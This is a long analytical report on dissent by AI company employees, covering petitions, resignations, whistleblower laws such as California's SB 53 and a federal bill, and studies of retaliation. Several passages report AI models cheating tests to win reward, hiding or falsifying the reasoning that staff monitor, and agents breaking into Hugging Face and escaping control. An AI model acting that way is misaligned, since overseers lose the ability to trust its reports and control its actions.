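| Google letter on Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build technology for war | None | Google let the contract lapse and adopted limits, which it later dropped |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Allow criticism and protect people who report risks | None | OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms, but did not accept every principle |
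| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | None | Both companies signed; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | Support international work on tools for pacing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Employers endorsed only the petition that asked nothing of them. There is a good argument for addressing the government, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, and no employer can negotiate with China. But the signers could have asked their companies for something too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would like developers to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the U.S. government.

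Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He compared it to engineers announcing that a bridge could make commuting much better while they disagree about whether it will collapse. Thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the statement implied, but thought that stronger wording would have put off signers. Szilard faced the same trade-off when he softened his petition in 1945. The mild text helped attract signers who could change company policy, but it also makes the list a poor guide to how many employees would support a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

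### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two Anthropic researchers resigned publicly in 2026, with very different results. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, left in February. He wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises, and that he had seen how hard it was for people, and for the company, to act on their values. He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry, and that the wave of warnings that month "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

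Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, and now he blamed the companies themselves. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

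His posts received more than 100 million views within days. They were purely strategy dissent, because news reports about them mention no leaked documents or broken laws.

Two Anthropic employees supported a colleague who had resigned, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

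Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon's description of the danger more than with his judgment of the company. In the passages Nolan quotes, neither says that Anthropic should stop or that employees should leave. Still, few experts have said anything comparable about their current employer's main product. Boisjoly put his fear of a fatal accident in a memorandum to his vice president, whereas Hubinger posted his fears publicly. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) still described Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science.

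*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press, though the company had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, said they agreed. President Trump dismissed such fears as a "hoax".

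On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could lead to extinction. He said a "startup mindset" of fixing mistakes later was wrong for such a powerful technology. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the same hearing that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Anthropic's witness as Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Both sides made general claims that were hard for the council to check.

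### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told reporters that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid the written reasoning that staff monitor, or wrote a misleading version of it.

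Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several complained that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a strong objection to the compromise some employees favoured, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Outside researchers would also be unable to examine a withheld model, so the public would depend even more on what employees were willing to say.

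The article does not show how common these doubts are. Mills gives no number for "many", and the sources were anonymous and were partly describing their colleagues' opinions. Two dozen people is a large group for a news report but a tiny share of the two companies' roughly 16,000 employees. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

### Where researchers get their leverage

The best AI researchers can say things in public that would have ended a career at a tobacco company, mainly because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that loses one of these researchers may fall behind, and a competitor may hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation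 to keep top researchers.

High pay also makes it easier for researchers to leave once they have earned enough. Many of the companies began as research laboratories where people argued openly, so they let staff post about AI on X with few restrictions. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can reach reporters and colleagues at other companies in minutes.

These advantages are unevenly spread. A recruiter or an ordinary software engineer is much easier to replace than a star researcher, which may explain why Nolan heard in May that employees had lost their leverage while Curi found in October that researchers had a great deal. Even star researchers can lose some leverage as AI takes over more of the work. Their best outside offers also tend to come from other AI developers, so they can threaten to join a competitor if they think one company is reckless, but have nowhere comparable to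 go if they think the whole race is. Their pay lets them leave, but it also gives them a reason to stay until their next shares vest. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance had limits when it dismissed three employees at the start of October.

### Did employees change company policy?

Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company had recently backed an Illinois bill requiring transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

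OpenAI said that it valued internal debate but that its policy depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were instead responding to safety incidents and a political backlash. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies had more to gain by shaping it than by opposing it.

The timing fits this second explanation at least as well. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats had written to the two companies about their escaped agents and called for hearings. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws cited similar incidents in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The letter and the statement both came before Coxon resigned. The News International's *Anthropic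 insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill. That may be right, but unlike Sharma in February, he was addressing politicians who were already alarmed.

Disputes between employees and management over military contracts, which preceded the summer's incidents, suggest that employees get further when outsiders are pushing in the same direction. Altman apologised and reopened OpenAI's deal while customers were also boycotting ChatGPT. At Google, where the public paid less attention, about 1,000 signatures led to no change that outsiders can see. Two cases cannot prove much, and the companies also differ in size and in how much they need any one researcher.

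The cancelled donation is the best evidence for the employees' claim, because researchers had objected to that particular group and Brockman could reverse his decision alone. But a large gift to fight AI regulation would also have looked bad to voters weeks before an election. The late support for the California bill is weaker evidence, because a company risks little by backing a bill it expects to pass anyway. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which at least shows that the company's opponents in this argument believed the researchers had influence. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner.

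The two explanations also overlap, because executives learn about a model's behavior in a test from the researchers who ran it, and those researchers help decide how alarming the results sound. So when OpenAI says that the technology drives its policy, it is partly describing its employees' judgment of that technology. Drafts and messages from before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would show whether its position on the state bills was already changing.

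### Why most employees stay

Few employees of AI companies have resigned in protest, and about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign a statement that their own chief executive had signed. Some probably were too busy, disliked petitions or thought the statement was too weak. But Axios reported in February that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without seriously damaging society.

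They have respectable reasons. If someone is going to build very powerful AI, it may be better for cautious people to build it first. Safety researchers need access to the strongest models, which only a few companies have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that researchers will need more capable models to make later ones safe, though he also favours binding rules to slow the race. Many employees expect AI to bring large benefits, such as medical advances, and would consider delay harmful.

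Coxon attacked the first of these reasons. Staff at every developer can tell themselves that their own company is the most responsible, but at most one group can be right. If they all act on that belief, they produce the race that each group says it is trying to make safer. An individual researcher who believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could still reasonably stay if leaving would raise that chance even slightly. Hubinger's estimate was higher and he stayed, so an employee who stays does not necessarily think the company's plan is safe.

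## Legal protection and reporting channels for AI employees

Evan Hubinger could warn publicly about AI and keep his job at Anthropic because the company tolerated his warnings. If it had fired him, American whistleblower law would probably not have protected him. As "A Right to Warn" argues, most of these laws protect private-sector employees only when they report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried its signers did not involve breaking the law.

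Congress has usually written whistleblower protections for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy, which got its protections in 1978, and the airlines, which are covered by the statute that John Barnett later used against Boeing. The law for U.S. government employees also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, but it does not extend to private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee.

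### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or using a contract to prevent those reports (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

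The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but not contractors. These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities presumably qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training, might not have qualified.

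The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and private evaluators are not on the list. Luskin (2025) adds in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act's other rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The other rules require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

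The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
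- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm from the federal government's lawful activities does not count.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but a report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing does not go to that person. This exception addresses the weakness in OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, under which Altman sat on the committee that reviewed safety. Unlike NASA's procedure, the act does not require a reasoned decision or allow an appeal.

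Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such a rule would have helped Gulden and Burch, because ExxonMobil never obeyed the preliminary order to reinstate them. The law provides for lawyers' fees, but Luskin points out that it does not spell out back pay or damages, or stop companies from sending disputes to private arbitration.

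### The late amendments to SB 53

In June 2025 an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments in late August and early September that restricted coverage to safety staff and narrowed what they could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Because the changes came so late, a California Assembly analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

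The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrower coverage "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the amendments. His spokesman said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

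The worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. It also exempts these reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. Gandhi's other concern, about unfair complaints, is more persuasive, although the law already excludes some of them by requiring reasonable cause.

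Employees covered by SB 53 can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, as Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper therefore overstates the act's limits when it says that staff are protected only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but the act uses that list to define which employees it covers. The newspaper's comparison with other industries also somewhat overstates the protection in aviation, where the statute covers reports of violations but not of every hazard.

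Staff outside safety roles still have some protection. SB 53 preserves an older section of California's Labor Code that protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, including a breach of SB 53 itself, to the government or a superior. Luskin also notes that California courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Grace Pierce lost her case under a similar rule in New Jersey because she could not identify a clear enough policy.

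### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. The bill protects reports of three things:

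1. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
2. a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI;
3. a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee would need only a reasonable belief, and no minimum number of deaths would apply. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if it moved slowly, as Gulden and Burch did. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

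LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the bill's protection for reports of danger its most important feature. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, agree but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Otherwise, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues work for groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers, but their objection is sound, because Merck, Boeing and NASA had all responded in some way to the warnings they received.

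The "substantial and specific danger" standard may also protect fewer disclosures than its supporters suggest. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required federal employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. But Vaughn Standley lost under that standard because the danger he described was only a possibility at some undefined time. An employee who can show that a particular model helps people make a pathogen should meet the standard, but one who predicts that the race to build superintelligence will end badly might not.

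Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether it covers unvested shares, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay. Another proposal would protect employees' immigration status. Such details can decide many cases. Over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed on narrow readings of the law, many because the employee worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after passing the act.

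The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Senator Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs a different committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman to support the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record lists it among more than 200 amendments for 24 June, all "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could vote on them later. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but in the Senate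 only the Armed Services Committee had. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the whistleblower amendment had not become law.

The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to invite comments before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards, and let state attorneys general enforce the resulting federal rules. The draft uses the same figures as SB 53 to define catastrophic risk. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a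 draft and thought Grassley's bill was stronger. Employees in California could lose protection if the final federal terms were narrower than their state's.

### New York and the European Union

New York's general labour law protects private-sector employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if that conduct is legal. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or, normally after trying to alert the employer, to a public body. The state relied on this existing protection when it passed its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An AI researcher in New York may therefore have wider protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

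In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, it also covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report to an authority without first telling the company. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous reporting channel to its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models.

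The EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches, which include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, so many safety complaints could qualify. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if earlier reports brought no adequate action or the danger is imminent. Employees in Paris or Dublin can use these rules far more easily than those in California, because protection against dismissal comes from each member state's employment law. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety.

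### The companies' own channels

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can raise concerns with a manager, human resources, the legal department, or an anonymous integrity hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main document on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report violations to the official in charge of the policy. Complaints about that official would go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who reported, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. This last promise goes further than SB 53, which does not protect public criticism.

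Google's code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind's staff. It directs concerns to managers, human resources or the compliance team, offers an anonymous helpline and prohibits retaliation. Meta's code has similar provisions. Both codes cover many kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, and neither was written with catastrophic AI risk in mind. However, SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to provide a channel for reporting concerns about that risk.

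None of these policies gives an outside body power to check how the company handled a particular report. Anthropic promised regular outside reviews of whether it was following its scaling policy, but these do not give employees a way to appeal how their complaints were handled. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. This information will not show how many employees used the internal channels or what happened to those employees, so outsiders will have little way to tell whether a channel works or employees distrust it.

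### Securities law

Anthropic's staff also gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company went public in November 2026. Employees of Google and Meta already had it. The act, which Gulden and Burch used against ExxonMobil, protects employees who report fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. The act also requires a listed company's audit committee to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting.

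The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards like those in the False Claims Act. An insider whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects. The act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An SEC rule also forbids anyone, including a private company such as OpenAI, to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law.

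Securities whistleblower laws help when a company has misled investors. If Anthropic hid a serious incident that would have affected its share price, an employee could report the concealment to the SEC as possible fraud. But employees have less to report if their company has warned investors about the dangers of AI, because the prospectus may already disclose that the product could be catastrophic.

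### Three employees under these rules

Suppose three employees of a large AI developer dissent in different ways. A safety tester tells a regulator that managers concealed an incident. A researcher gives unpublished test results to a private evaluator without permission. An engineer writes publicly that the company's strategy is reckless. In the table, each employee works where the law in question applies.

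| Law | Tester who tells a regulator | Researcher who tells an evaluator | Engineer who criticises the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the company broke the act or there is a catastrophic danger | No | No |
| California's older whistleblower law | Yes, if the company broke a law | No | No |
| New York labour law | Yes, for a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger | No | No |
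| EU directive | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Probably not | Only if the post exposes a breach and meets the conditions for going public |
| Securities law, at a listed company | Yes, if the company misled investors and the tester tells the SEC | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, for a breach of federal law or a poor response to a specific danger | No | No |

In all these cases a reasonable belief is enough, even if it is mistaken. In California, the tester's position depends heavily on the incident. If a model escaped control and injured someone, the company had to report it within 15 days, and hiding it was illegal. No injuries were reported in the Hugging Face break-in, so an incident like that might be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Otherwise the tester would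 have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had made false statements about catastrophic risk, or that such a danger still existed.

A researcher who shares results with an outside evaluator has the weakest protection relative to how useful the disclosure is. An evaluator such as METR may understand the results better than any government office, but American whistleblower laws do not generally protect disclosures to private evaluators. Balesni, who says that OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations, would face this problem. The researcher could instead send the results to the Attorney General, who could then ask an evaluator for help. If sharing results is part of the researcher's job, the outcome of a dispute depends on what the employer authorised.

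Gitau and colleagues point out that the evaluator's own staff often work under a partnership between their organisation and the developer, so they are not the developer's employees or contractors under Grassley's bill. These staff may be the first to notice that a company has reported only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

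An engineer who publicly calls their employer reckless has to rely mainly on the employer's tolerance. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements would help, but it does not guarantee that an employee who attacks the company's strategy will keep the job. California forbids employers to control their staff's political activities, which might protect an engineer who campaigned for a law to slow AI development, but calling the employer reckless is less clearly political. To get whistleblower protection, the engineer would have to report a particular danger or breach to an official instead of posting the criticism.

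## What dissent cost the people who did it

Estimates of how much an employee risks by speaking up depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Surveys of ordinary workers suggest that most people who report wrongdoing are not punished. Among whistleblowers who went to court or the press, about four in five say their employer retaliated. Both findings can be true, because people seldom go to court when their manager has fixed the problem.

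### How common retaliation is

In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing at work, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation, according to CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Of those who kept quiet, 46% did so partly because they feared retaliation.

Rates were much higher in later surveys. Likelier, a website that compiles such figures, cites 44% for the United States in 2018 and 46% for a survey of 42 countries in 2023. Changes in the questions or the sample may explain part of the rise, since retaliation by American managers probably did not double in seven years.

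Much of this retaliation is milder than dismissal. Among people who reported retaliation in a study described by INFORMS, a society for operations researchers, 15% had received a poor appraisal, 14% had been monitored more closely and 11% said co-workers had stopped socialising with them. Whistleblowers with less support from colleagues suffered worse retaliation. All these figures depend on employees' own judgment of why they were treated as they were, and some of the poor appraisals may have been deserved.

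The rate of retaliation also varies with who receives the complaint. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2013) cites survey results in which 17% of employees who went first to their supervisor experienced retaliation, compared with 27% of those who went to upper management and 40% of those who used a company hotline. People may call a hotline because their supervisor is involved or because the matter is serious, so these figures don't prove that using one increases the risk.

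The employment law firm Outten & Golden (2026) surveyed workers on whether they felt comfortable voicing concerns or dissent without fear of retaliation. Of those who answered, 73% felt comfortable, 10% did not and 17% could not say.

### Losing the job

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, and about ten of these employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 or so whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

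That percentage represents about 14 people, and its meaning is partly unclear because nearly a third of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these employees had lost their jobs for speaking out or had spoken out because they lost their jobs.

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers in 17 fraud cases that drug companies had settled. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused. Eighteen of these insiders had first tried to solve the problem internally, and 12 said their superiors dismissed the complaint and told them to do as instructed. Eighteen reported pressure from the company afterwards. Five said they had lost their jobs, and four said the company had offered them inducements such as money or a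 promotion.

Some of the pressure would have been hard to prove. Managers gave one employee more difficult doctors to sell to and a more distant territory. Changes like these made sales targets impossible to meet, which gave the company a pretext for dismissal. The paper is roughly a summary of conversations with 26 people, as Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) said in mocking it. It can still explain how retaliation works, though it cannot establish how common it is.

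The largest study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law that let Dinesh Thakur claim a share of Ranbaxy's settlement. Among 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the company fired them, 16% reported harassment and 6% reported a demotion, while 20% described no retaliation. Companies had ignored the complaint in 60% of cases and investigated it internally in 6%.

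The people making these accusations were suing their employers and could also claim damages for retaliation. The three studies agree closely on how many whistleblowers suffered, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all three began with disputes that had ended in a public accusation.

### Pay and reputation

Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 of the whistleblowers through a professional networking site. On average, they took 1.1 years to start another job. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry. Only six had been senior managers, and none of them moved straight to a job as good as their last.

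In 2018, Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers, mostly from the United States and Britain, for *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* and found much worse outcomes. Respondents who had been out of work were unemployed for an average of three and a half years. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, about 71% said their industry had blacklisted them.

The samples explain much of the difference. Kenny and Fotaki surveyed only people who had left their position because they spoke out, and found many of them through support groups, which people tend to approach when things have gone badly. People with an up-to-date professional profile, by contrast, have probably found work. The typical gap between jobs likely lies between the two estimates.

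Estimates of lost income differ in the same way. Dey and colleagues matched 86 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and rank. They had no pay records, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. By this measure, the whistleblowers' income after the lawsuits was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than their coworkers', or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss, so the true fall may be greater. Of the 60 people who told Kenny and Fotaki their income before and after speaking out, 40 earned less afterwards and 11 earned more.

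None of these researchers measured dissenters' loss of access to their work. This loss can matter more to a scientist than salary, because the data, equipment and colleagues are often in one place. The closest evidence is that only two of the 22 insiders Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after their cases. McDonald went on to redesign the shuttle's booster joints, while Boisjoly never returned to his job.

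### Legal bills and awards

Forty of Kenny and Fotaki's respondents estimated their legal costs. Of these, 23 had spent more than £10,000, including 10 who had spent more than £100,000. Disputes also take time that people could have spent looking for work. Of the 61 people who estimated the hours they had put into their disclosure, 24 had spent more than 1,000.

A successful fraud case can more than repay a whistleblower's financial losses. The whistleblowers in the drug cases received between $100,000 and $42 million after fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. But the cases took an average of 4.9 years, and at least eight insiders described devastating financial losses. One sold two houses and lost his retirement savings. Most thought the money was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers, but 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

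Dey and colleagues also worked out what an employee could expect before knowing how a case would end. About 18.5% of lawsuits settled, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and whistleblowers received about 20% of the money:

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

They concluded that the average settlement of $140,000 largely offsets a loss of $6,500 a year. That seems too optimistic. An employee on $75,000 who earns nothing for 1.1 years loses about $82,500, and the remaining $57,500 covers the later loss for only about nine years. More than four-fifths of cases also produced no settlement, so the average doesn't show what most employees received.

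Rewards seem to encourage people to come forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. False Claims Act cases are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills.

### Health and family

In *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing*, Park and Lewis (2018) surveyed 127 South Koreans whom the news media had identified as whistleblowers. On average, they had spoken out six years earlier, and 81 had lost their jobs for it. The researchers asked to what extent they had experienced each of 36 problems, such as insomnia, anger and suicidal feelings, over the previous six months. Emotional problems were the most severe.

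Those who had been dismissed reported somewhat worse health, but the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for household income. Park and Lewis suggest that low income harms health more than the dismissal itself does. That is plausible, though illness can also reduce income. Allies may make it easier to speak out, but people who had done so in a group were no better off emotionally than those who had acted alone, and members of larger groups had more physical symptoms.

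Earlier surveys found that distress was very common. Park and Lewis cite a 1999 study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe in which 84% of whistleblowers had suffered depression or anxiety and 69% had declining physical health. Half of the 26 people in the drug-fraud interviews reported stress-related illness, and six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have fallen ill or divorced anyway. Dey et al. compared 86 whistleblowers, each with a matched colleague, and found no difference in divorce. They could easily have missed a moderate effect in a sample that small, and they had no medical records.

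### How often retaliation complaints succeed

Employees who complain to the U.S. government about retaliation seldom win a formal ruling. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that Gulden and Burch used against ExxonMobil. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. By May 2011, OSHA had upheld 21 complaints under the act and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011).

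These figures leave out settlements. In 2014 OSHA made 3,271 decisions under all the whistleblower laws it handled, according to Safety News Alert. It upheld 2% of the complaints and dismissed 51%. Employees withdrew 22%, and about 23% ended in a settlement. Counting settlements as successes raises the success rate from 2% to about 25%. That probably overstates how often employees succeeded, because a settlement can mean anything from full compensation to a small payment to end the case, and the terms are often secret.

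A dismissed complaint does not prove that the employer behaved well. Employees who win a ruling may not be helped much by it, as Gulden and Burch found.

### Who is missing from the studies

The best-known cases, and samples drawn from lawsuits, news stories and support groups, leave out people whose managers fixed the problem, so they overstate how much speaking up generally harms those who do it.

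Other gaps in the evidence may make the harm look smaller than it is. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed only people whose cases had succeeded, so all of them had received money. People who sign a settlement with a secrecy clause may be unable to take part in research. Those who speak out have presumably decided that they can bear the consequences, so people who stayed silent might have suffered more if they had spoken out.

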